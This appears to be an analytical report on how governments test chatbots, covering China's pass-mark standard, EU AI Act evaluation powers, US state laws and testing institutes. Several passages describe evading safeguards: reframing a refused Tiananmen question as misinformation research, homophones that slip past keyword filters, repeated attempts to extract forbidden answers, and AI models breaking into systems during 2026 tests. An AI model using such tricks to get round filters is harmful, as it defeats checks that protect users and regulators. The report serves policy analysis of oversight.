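A model can pass every question in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of no failures in 1,000 questions is (1 − *f*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.3%, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 0.3%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of questions, so with 300 questions it is about 1%. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a popular chatbot that received a million questions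 of this kind in a month could give 3,000 bad answers, and a test with 1,000 questions would still find no failures about one time in twenty.

All these figures are valid only if the bank fairly represents the questions that matter. A company could write easy questions or train its model on the bank, and no formula corrects for that, so the real uncertainty is larger than the stated margins.

### How one overall mark hides a weak subject

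The content test produces one overall rate for all 31 risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 50 accounts for 2.5% of the score. A model that fails all 50, for example by writing a separatist pamphlet every time somebody asks for one, could still pass comfortably with a qualified rate of 97.5% if it answers everything else well.

A model that fails every question on one subject doesn't need perfect answers on the rest to pass. The overall rate is 0.025 × *w* + 0.975 × *r*, where *w* is the rate on the weak subject and *r* the rate on everything else. If *w* is zero, *r* has to be only about 92.3% for the total to reach 90%. A model that is perfect elsewhere can fail every question in three subjects of 50 questions each and still reach 92.5%, which almost guarantees a pass on a sample of 1,000. Failing four subjects, equal to half the number of risks in the group that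 the government cares about most, would put it at exactly 90%.

The refusal tests have the same weakness. Each kind of question to refuse needs only 20 examples in a bank of 500, or 4% of the total. If one kind has only 20, a model that never refuses it and always refuses the others has a refusal rate of 96%, and passes on a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. The bank of questions to answer is meant to prevent something close to the opposite problem, a chatbot that declines whole subjects, but a chatbot could decline every question about Chinese history and pass just as often if the bank has only the minimum of 20.

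Even testers who look at the subjects one by one learn little from samples of this size. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 questions contains about 25 on a subject that has the minimum of 50. If the model answers all 25 well, its true failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 11%. To estimate a rate near 90% to within three points, a tester needs about 385 questions on each subject, or roughly 12,000 for all 31 risks. The banks that the Wall Street Journal described are large enough for this, but a bank of the minimum size is far too small. A large bank helps only if somebody scores each subject separately, which the standard does not require.

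The filing form may show some weaknesses that the overall mark hides. According to the handbook, it has separate entries for intellectual property and trade secrets, for ethnicity, belief and gender, and for refusals. An official might therefore notice that a model does badly on discrimination. But a broader entry could still hide a serious problem with one risk, such as separatism. The overall mark also gives every failure the same weight, so a call to overthrow the government lowers it no more than a careless remark about pensioners.

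Languages raise a similar problem. The bank must cover every language and type of output that the service offers, such as text, images and video, but the minimum of 2,000 questions applies to all of them together. A company could meet it with 1,900 questions in Chinese and 100 in English. A model that failed half of the English questions would then lose only 2.5 percentage points. Matt Sheehan told Woo that, in recent testing, Chinese chatbots were easier to trick into unsafe answers than American ones when questioned in English. A bank mostly in Chinese would probably miss this.

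### One question at a time

In all three tests, the tester asks a question and scores the answer. Appendix B doesn't describe follow-up questions, so the tests sample only the start of a conversation. It also doesn't specify how often to repeat a question, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different tries.

Bit Wise gives an invented example of the gap. A user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests, and the model declines to answer. The user then claims to be studying how foreign media spread misinformation about the event and asks for examples of the false stories. The model lists them and, in doing so, recounts what happened. Its response to the original question would have passed the test. Bit Wise adds that this trick is too simple to work on Chinese chatbots on the market, and that a separate Chinese standard on the security of machine learning covers resistance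 to attacks in more detail. But the question tests don't measure that resistance. A question bank can include loaded or disguised questions, which is a mild form of red teaming, but testers using a fixed list cannot adapt the next question to the model's last answer.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting a forbidden answer. A model can pass while wrongly answering up to 5% of the questions it should refuse. If a user tries ten different questions and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one forbidden answer is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, because a model may refuse every version of a request, or higher, because a user may learn from each refusal what to change. Sheehan thinks a motivated user can still get dangerous information out of Chinese chatbots with tricks, which is consistent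 with a refusal rate of 95% or even 99% on single questions.

To deal with persistent users, the standard requires companies to monitor what users type and publish a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, and the 2025 standard leaves the number to the company. Bit Wise reports that a chat usually closes once the model has refused, which also makes a second attempt harder. These measures can work well against someone who keeps repeating a crude question, but they work less well if the user rephrases it politely, because the software can only count messages it recognises as forbidden.

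## Powers to test released models outside China

The European Union can demand much deeper access to a released model than Chinese officials get from a pair of test accounts. Its regulator may ask for the weights, the source code and anything else the company's employees can access. By early December 2026, however, the regulator was publicly known to have used only its power to request information. American states mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models, mostly with the companies' consent. None of these arrangements has an official pass mark like China's 90%.

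### What European law asks of the companies

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these companies to evaluate their own models, including by adversarial testing (the law's term for red teaming), and to document what they did.

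The Act doesn't specify a method, but a voluntary code of practice provides much of the detail. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and those that haven't must comply with the law in some other way. The code's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Each signatory defines its own measurable levels of risk, decides which level is acceptable, adds a safety margin and justifies the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies therefore write much of the specification, as they do in China, but the dangers it covers are different.

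After release, a signatory must run lighter tests at trigger points it chose in advance, such as a set date or the opening of the model to new users. It must also monitor the model in use, including inside its own products, so the monitoring also covers filters and settings. If it plans a change that would materially undermine its case for the model's safety, it must repeat the full assessment before releasing the new version to the public. On paper this is stricter than the Chinese standard, under which the new assessment follows the update. But the company judges whether the change is material, and a slightly looser output filter may never count as material.

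For its most capable models, the company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a stronger one is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. A company that launched a new flagship every four months would have to submit a report for each launch but might never reach the six-month deadline for any of them. Regular updates could then stop covering an older model with millions of users, although the company would still have to monitor it.

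Each report must include at least five random inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five examples are enough to show an official what a test looked like, but too few to confirm a score. If 10% of a model's outputs were bad, a random sample of five would include no bad ones about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, which an official would need to check a company's figures.

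The code does more for outside testers. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then compare the model with and without its safeguards, as with Guangzhou's moderated and unmoderated accounts. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which helps keep the questions usable for later tests. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, signatories write the criteria for choosing evaluators, and after a bad result they only have to reconsider their own risk assessments.

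Companies must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The AI Office can use these reports to decide what to investigate, but only after the harm has happened.

### What the AI Office can demand

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do so when the information a company supplied is insufficient to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The article sets no schedule, so a model could be evaluated three times in a year or not at all.

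*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's access rules. Evaluators may get access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that employees have, and it can set a minimum connection speed so that a company can't stall a test by slowing the model down. These rules allow much of the access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors.

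The Commission may also order a company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This partly solves a problem with special test accounts, because the company could not read the evaluators' questions afterwards and train on them. The company would still know that an evaluation was under way, since the formal request has to state its purpose and legal basis.

Outside experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must check whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company and review their contracts with such companies over at least the previous 12 months. There are probably few people who understand frontier models and have had no recent dealings with the companies that build them.

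The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require safeguards, restrict a model's sale or order a recall. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. Unlike the Chinese test, the EU system doesn't set a score that a model must reach. Companies are fined for breaching their duties or refusing to cooperate, and a poor evaluation result would serve as evidence of a breach.

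### What the AI Office has done so far

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the regulation on evaluations followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before then, the Commission depended on developers to grant access voluntarily, as OpenAI did with a new model. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would get access too, "if needed", once the powers applied.

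The AI Office's powers escalate from requesting information to evaluating the model to ordering changes, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Before using these powers, the Commission prefers to hold informal technical talks, which it calls its first tool of choice.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in Europe and saw the process from their side. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

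The most closely watched requests concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies more questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

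Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Office had therefore not yet begun an evaluation for either company, and the Commission has not announced one for any other company. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, but the Commission has not said whether the panel issued an alert.

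Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The dispute matters less for a chatbot already on sale, because the exemption would not protect it.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They expected the chapter's duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies'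 own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The public record so far gives their complaint some support, since the Commission has collected many documents but hasn't shown that it can reproduce a company's test results.

Europe's clearest case about a live chatbot's output came under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Since 2 December the amended AI Act has itself banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A tester could write questions to check compliance with that ban far more easily than questions to assess "systemic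 risk".

The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules require continuous risk management throughout a system's life. *Who judges the judges?* argues that governance in practice still consists of documents written once and periodic audits, which would leave nobody measuring a system's compliance between audits.

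### American laws about safety plans

The three main state laws on frontier AI regulate the company's safety process, and none of them makes officials question a chatbot.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to test every quarter whether its models help with biological weapons, stopping those tests can be a violation. Developers can reduce this legal risk by promising less in their frameworks.

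New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The state has already opened registration. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law applies from 2027 and the audit requirement from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can catch a company that falsely claims to have run a test, and neither of the other two laws provides for this as directly. But an annual audit is a slow way to monitor a product whose settings may change every week.

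At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled the minimum those auditors should check. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, which could be costly for a firm that sells to the government.

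South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the most comparable national law elsewhere. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and lets the science ministry investigate suspected violations and order corrections. It doesn't set up regular government tests of released models.

### Political neutrality as a purchasing condition

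The United States has a rule about the political content of chatbots, but it applies to what federal agencies buy. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and openness about uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, and the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that should not shape a model's answers.

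Like China's list of 31 risks, this is a content specification, but it applies much more narrowly because a company can ignore it and still sell to everyone except the federal government. However, a developer may not want to maintain two versions of its model, so the condition could also affect what the public gets.

In a December 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, explained how agencies should check compliance. They collect documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases an agency can ask for more, including the vendor's own tests for bias. The memorandum prescribes no question bank, sample size or pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same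 model.

Part of the neutrality rule would be hard to test. The order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Inspectors could ask a model 1,000 questions and measure whether its answers lean to one side, but not whether anyone intended them to. Documents such as the hidden system instructions are better evidence of intent, so relying on paperwork is more sensible than it first looks. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

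### Government institutes that test by agreement

Outside China, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) come closest to state-run testing. Their own staff question models, mainly to look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Neither can compel a company to take part or penalize it for poor results. The European code's drafters noted that the British institute had hired leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it had no regulation to enforce.

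The companies decide how much access to give the institutes, and they can give a lot. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute received model versions without the usual safeguards and could look inside the safety system. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company has little reason to publicise a partnership that went badly. Even so, the fast repair suggests that a tester without legal powers can get a live product changed when the company wants the help.

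Consent matters less when a company publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then download the model. In September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Besides measuring skill and security, CAISI tested how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. This was a test of political content in which the American government decided which claims counted as misleading. No penalty followed automatically, but a bad report from CAISI may well discourage customers.

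### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A visiting tester sees what the company chooses to show during a short engagement. To address this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing evaluators inside frontier labs, alongside mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

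David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, often by backing rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would help shape rules that its future competitors would have to follow. But the rules would apply to frontier labs, so Anthropic would bear the cost of complying from the first day, while a small company building an ordinary chatbot would not. The objection also doesn't address whether resident evaluators would find problems that visitors miss.

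The EU is exploring a similar idea. Its AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on what the European Commission's *Call for participants* terms "embedded evaluation", in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The office wants views on who should grade the evaluators, whether they should stay permanently or for fixed periods, and on what grounds a company could redact their findings.

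Evaluators who stay at a company for months could read incident records and watch a filter change in real time, which isn't possible when testing with a question bank. They could also come to depend on the company's cooperation and goodwill. The AI Office has raised cooling-off periods and rotation as possible safeguards.

### The systems compared

The table sets these systems beside China's on the five parts of a testing system.

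| System | Authority and access | Specification | Questions | Scoring | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filing procedure; test accounts with and without moderation | 31 listed risks, which companies interpret | Company's bank of at least 2,000 for the content test; officials' questions unpublished | Pass marks for company self-tests; officials' scoring unpublished | No filing and so no lawful launch; correction or shutdown later |
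| European Union | AI Act; access up to employee level on demand | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks; companies set the acceptable levels | Chosen by companies and evaluators | No official pass mark | Fines, restrictions or recall; none announced by early December 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Duties to disclose and report; outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Legal duties and the company's own safety framework | No official bank | No official pass mark | Fines for breaking the law |
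| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments; outside auditors | Minimum standards for internal controls, due January 2027 | No official bank | Left to auditors until standards exist | No legal penalty |
| US federal purchasing | Contract terms; vendor's documents | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | No official bank; users can report answers | Agency's judgment | Loss of the contract and possible removal costs |
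| UK and US institutes | Company consent, or download of published weights | No binding rules for the model | Written or chosen by the institute | Institute's own methods | No direct penalty; the company may fix the flaw |

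## Keeping the test up to date when the rules change

A Chinese chatbot that passed its test in July 2025 could have been breaking the rules a few weeks later, even if no one had changed it. In early August, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested the official response to a filmed case of teenage bullying, and police beat some of the protesters. By 5 August, the microblogging site Weibo was blocking searches about the incident, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. A question bank written in July could not have included a question about the protests.

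### What changes

Laws change slowly and in public, but an event can make a subject sensitive within hours, and officials can give instructions privately. The Party's Central Propaganda Department traditionally directed how the press covered emergencies, and the CAC now does much of this online. China Media Project reports that in 2025 a government plan for emergencies assigned the CAC to coordinate the response to "information security emergencies". No private instructions to chatbot companies have become public, so it is unclear how detailed they are.

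Officials can also start to interpret the same wording more strictly. "Harming the national image", for example, could cover very little criticism or almost all of it. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which China's leaders tighten ideological control when they feel strong and put growth first when they feel weak. In mid-2025, they wrote, the leaders were confident about Chinese AI but worried about the economy, and for the first time since 2017 these two conditions favored opposite policies. A company that learned in 2023 how much criticism officials would tolerate might therefore be wrong about that limit two years later.

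The standard has a catch-all for legally prohibited content, so a law that bans a new kind of content changes what counts as failing the test, even if the standard stays the same.

### The Chinese updating cycle

In the standard's reference appendix, the State Administration for Market Regulation tells companies to update their keyword library at least once a week and their question banks at least once a month, or sooner if circumstances require it. The appendix doesn't specify how much has to change, so a company could replace one question out of 2,000 and still meet the monthly minimum.

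The company also has to find out what the new rules are. The standard requires it to employ monitoring staff, whose duties include following national policy and analysing complaints. A reviewer interviews these employees and looks for records showing that their work improved the chatbot's output. The staff can read a published law, but to learn that a subject has just become sensitive, they may have to watch what disappears from social media, call people at other companies or ask an official. The Hangzhou employee described a first filing as "guessing and adjusting", and this work is probably similar.

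Companies seem to guess differently about what the rules require. When China Media Project asked several chatbots about the bullying case, ByteDance's Doubao gave some information and suggested talking about something else, while others refused. DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 also refused to discuss the trial of the journalist Huang Xueqin for "subverting state power", but Doubao and Baidu's Ernie described it in detail. The companies may have received different instructions, or applied the same ones with different care.

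### A topic that becomes forbidden on day 0

The timing is worst for the regulator when a topic becomes forbidden just after a company has updated both its keywords and its question banks, because the next updates are then as far away as possible.

| Step | Latest day the standard allows | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword update | Day 7 | Filters can block messages that contain the new words |
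| New test questions | About day 30 | None yet, but the company can now measure the problem |
| Model adjustment | No fixed day; "promptly" once the company finds a problem | The trained model itself avoids the forbidden answer |
| Next full self-test | No fixed day; after an "important" update | None directly, but the company learns whether the adjustment worked |

If the company needs three weeks to retrain the model and another week to test it, the cycle ends around day 58. But the last two steps have no deadline, so the schedule has no overall limit. If the company decides the retraining was not an important update, it doesn't have to repeat the full test. Even a repeated test may not reveal a problem with the new topic, since a few bad answers barely affect the overall mark.

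If topics become forbidden at random times, the average wait is half the update interval, or 3.5 days for weekly keywords and about 15 for monthly questions. That is still slow for news. In a hypothetical case where public interest in an event halves every two days, the share of all questions about it that users ask before day *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/2). They have asked 91% of them by day 7, and hardly anyone is still asking when the new test questions arrive on day 30. Monthly question banks therefore suit lasting rules, such as those on discrimination, much better than breaking news.

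Companies can update their filters before they change the model, because adding a word to a list takes only minutes. The chatbots' answers about Jiangyou suggest that companies did something like this. DeepSeek's chatbot began to write about the protests, and then the whole answer vanished, as if an output filter had caught it. When the researchers typed "Jiangyou police beat people", Ernie replied that the phrase was inaccurate because police officers protect the public. The reply appeared all at once instead of word by word, so it looks like a prepared text triggered by certain words.

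Keywords are also easy to avoid. Chinese internet users replaced "Jiangyou" with the word for soy sauce, which sounds almost the same. DeepSeek's chatbot still refused to discuss the "soy sauce bullying incident", but Ernie and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 gave some information about it.

Retraining may matter less for new events than the table suggests. A model's training data doesn't cover events after training ends, so a chatbot usually gets information about yesterday's protest by searching the web. Censors can limit what it finds by deleting web pages, but this doesn't always work. Kimi-K2 gave China Media Project a detailed account of a driver who had hit a crowd outside a primary school, using WeChat articles that were no longer online.

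Developers can't apply any of these updates to a model that someone has downloaded to their own computer, although such a model also has no information about events after its training. For models that companies install on phones and other devices, the standard requires regular updates to the keyword list whenever the device is online.

### The 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots

A company can also comply with a new rule by removing the feature it applies to. Several of China's largest chatbot companies did this in the summer of 2026, when rules on AI companions took effect.

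*Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the CAC and four other government bodies issued the rules on 10 April. The rules came into force on 15 July and cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service bots, workplace assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

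Companies had far more warning than they did about Jiangyou. The CAC's draft came out on 27 December 2025, 200 days before the rules took effect, and the final text appeared 96 days before. However, a company that adjusted its product to the draft would have prepared for the wrong rules. The draft covered "emotional interaction" of any length, while the final version, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, covers only continuing emotional interaction. The draft might have covered a bot that briefly comforts an angry customer, but the final rules probably don't. Chen He, a writer quoted in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, had expected significant changes because the 2023 rules on generative AI also changed a great deal from their draft.

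The final rules require companies to notice when a user is in distress and to step in during a crisis. They forbid chatbots to act as virtual partners or relatives for minors, or to indulge users so much that they become dependent. Even the seemingly simple duty to remind users how long they have been chatting is reported in two ways. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes a mandatory reminder after more than two hours of continuous use. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes a reminder every two hours for users who seem overly reliant on the service. The second version requires a judgement about the user's state of mind, while the first requires only a timer.

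Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users of Doubao and Qwen that customised agents would go offline by the 15th, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). ByteDance attributed this to "product function adjustments" and did not mention the rules, but the date makes the connection hard to doubt. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users protested because they were losing their chat histories.

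The companies probably removed more than the rules required. People had also used these agents to learn languages and write scenes, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), and many of those uses would have been exempt. But a user can turn a friendly language tutor into a companion by confiding in it every evening. To keep the feature, a company would have had to watch for this across a huge number of agents, many of which users had made. Anyone can confirm in seconds that a feature is gone, but the standard's question banks would hardly have helped a company that kept it, because a tester who asks one question at a time can't see whether a chatbot makes people dependent over several weeks.

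These products also faced other pressure from regulators. Three weeks before the companion rules, Chinese regulators issued measures that require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities affecting people's emotions or health, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In June 2025, the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the company behind the chat app Zhumengdao over sexually suggestive content that harmed minors.

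ByteDance kept offering companions through Maoxiang, a sister app to Doubao, and gave Doubao users three months to move their data there. This keeps the regulated activity away from its main chatbot. Sixth Tone found that other companies reported an influx of former Doubao and Qwen users and started checking identities. The rules therefore changed where people talked to AI companions, but it is much less clear whether they reduced total use.

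### Whether the scoring keeps up

New questions are of little use if the scorer still applies the old rule. A human examiner can learn the new rule from a memo, but an automated judge needs new instructions, examples or training, and someone then has to check that it applies the rule correctly.

Testers should check that a judge is both reliable (it gives the same verdict when it scores the same answer again) and valid (its verdicts are correct under the rule). A judge that passes every answer is perfectly reliable but detects no violations.

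*Who judges the judges?*, which compared four small judges with human annotations, mainly measured validity. For each case, its author, Jehanne Dussert, recorded the correct answers to four yes-or-no questions, and the judges then answered the same questions in three different orders. Averaged over the three orders, Mistral 7B agreed with the annotations 51.5% of the time and Phi-4-mini 69.1%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

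Phi-4-mini's agreement also depended on the order of the questions. It was 74.5% when Dussert reversed them and 60.7% when she shuffled them. Mistral 7B scored 51.5% in every order, and its reasons nearly always matched its verdicts. A company that checked only for consistency would therefore have preferred Mistral, even though it was the worse judge.

These numbers are rough because each subject had about ten cases, giving a margin of error of 15 to 30 percentage points per subject, and outside experts had not checked the annotations. The experiment is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

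In one of her smaller experiments, Dussert added five worked examples per subject to the judges' instructions, which is a quick way to teach a judge a new rule. Agreement rose by 11.8 points for Gemma 3 4B and by 8.3 points for Phi-4-mini. Qwen3 1.7B stayed about the same overall, but it improved by 43.7 points on prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into a model's input) and got 30 points worse on human oversight. A company therefore needs to retest a judge on the old rules after teaching it a new one.

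A judge can give consistent verdicts even when its reasoning is poor. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges repeatedly check whether two simulated workplace applications followed their instructions. One application wrote performance reviews and the other wrote career statements. The judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala also grouped their explanations by meaning and measured what share fell into the largest group. For instructions that required counting words, this share was as low as about 19%. A judge could decide 20 times that a text was short enough while giving many different word counts.

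Dussert's judges seem less stable than Shergadwala's partly because Shergadwala repeated the same task, while Dussert changed the order of the questions. The weak explanations matter most when a company fails a test and wants to know why, because a second run could give the same verdict for a different reason. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check exactly, such as length, and automated judges only for questions of meaning.

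### Comparing scores over time

Suppose a chatbot's qualified rate was 94% in January and 93% in June. Between the two tests, officials tightened a rule, and the company replaced some questions and bought a new judge, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. The model may have become slightly worse, but the changes to the test could also explain the drop.

Anchor questions, a fixed set that the tester asks in every round alongside new ones, help to separate these causes. The tester also stores the answers and records which version of the rules and which judge produced each score. In June, the tester can then rescore January's answers under the new rules.

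| Answers to 1,000 anchor questions | Rules | Qualified rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | January | 94% |
| January | June | 90% |
| June | June | 93% |

In this invented example, the stricter rules lowered the score by four points and the changed answers raised it by three, so the model improved even though its published score fell. The four-point drop comes from scoring the same answers twice, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't affect it. The three-point gain comes from comparing two separate sets of answers, but it is larger than the margin of about 2.4 points expected from chance with two independent samples of this size. If the judge has also changed, the tester can have both judges score January's answers under the same rules.

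Anchor questions lose their value if companies learn them, because the score then rises without any wider improvement. Some also become obsolete. In the invented country from earlier, the correct answer to a question about the March election changes after the court annuls the result. The tester can keep the anchors secret and replace a few in each round, as long as enough remain to compare one round with the next.

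The Chinese standard doesn't require anchor questions, and the published accounts of the filing procedure don't mention them. A company could keep its own set, but the CAC couldn't use the results to compare companies unless they all used the same questions.

Dated rules are easier to introduce, and Chinese standards already use them in a limited way. When a standard cites another document with a date, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition does. The chatbot standard gives no date for its only binding reference, a list of terms, or for its ban on content that other laws prohibit. Two test reports can therefore cite GB/T 45654-2025 even though the tests applied different rules. A dated list of every rule in force on the day of the test would solve this, except for rules that officials don't want to write down.

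### Secret rules and secret questions

Keeping the rules secret makes a test harder to cheat, because a company that knows every forbidden topic can train its model on only those topics. Unpublished rules are also quicker to change, since an official can add a topic in an afternoon, while the companion rules took 200 days to go from draft to enforcement. Publishing a banned topic can also draw attention to it. If the CAC had announced in August 2025 that chatbots must not discuss the Jiangyou protests, it would have publicized the protests nationwide.

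But a company can't reliably follow a rule it doesn't know. If it fails the test without an explanation, as the company in Hangzhou did, it can't tell what to fix and has little basis for an appeal. Officials could also treat two companies differently without either being able to prove it. Users don't know whether a model refuses because the state requires it or because the company is being cautious.

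Uncertainty also encourages companies to block too much. Suppose a company thinks a topic has a probability *p* of being forbidden, a violation would cost it *F*, and answering questions on the topic is worth *V*. It is better off blocking the topic whenever *p* × *F* is greater than *V*. If a violation costs 10 million yuan and the topic is worth 200,000, the company should block it if the chance that it is forbidden is above 2%. A clear published rule moves that probability close to 0% or 100% for most topics, so the company can safely answer many more questions.

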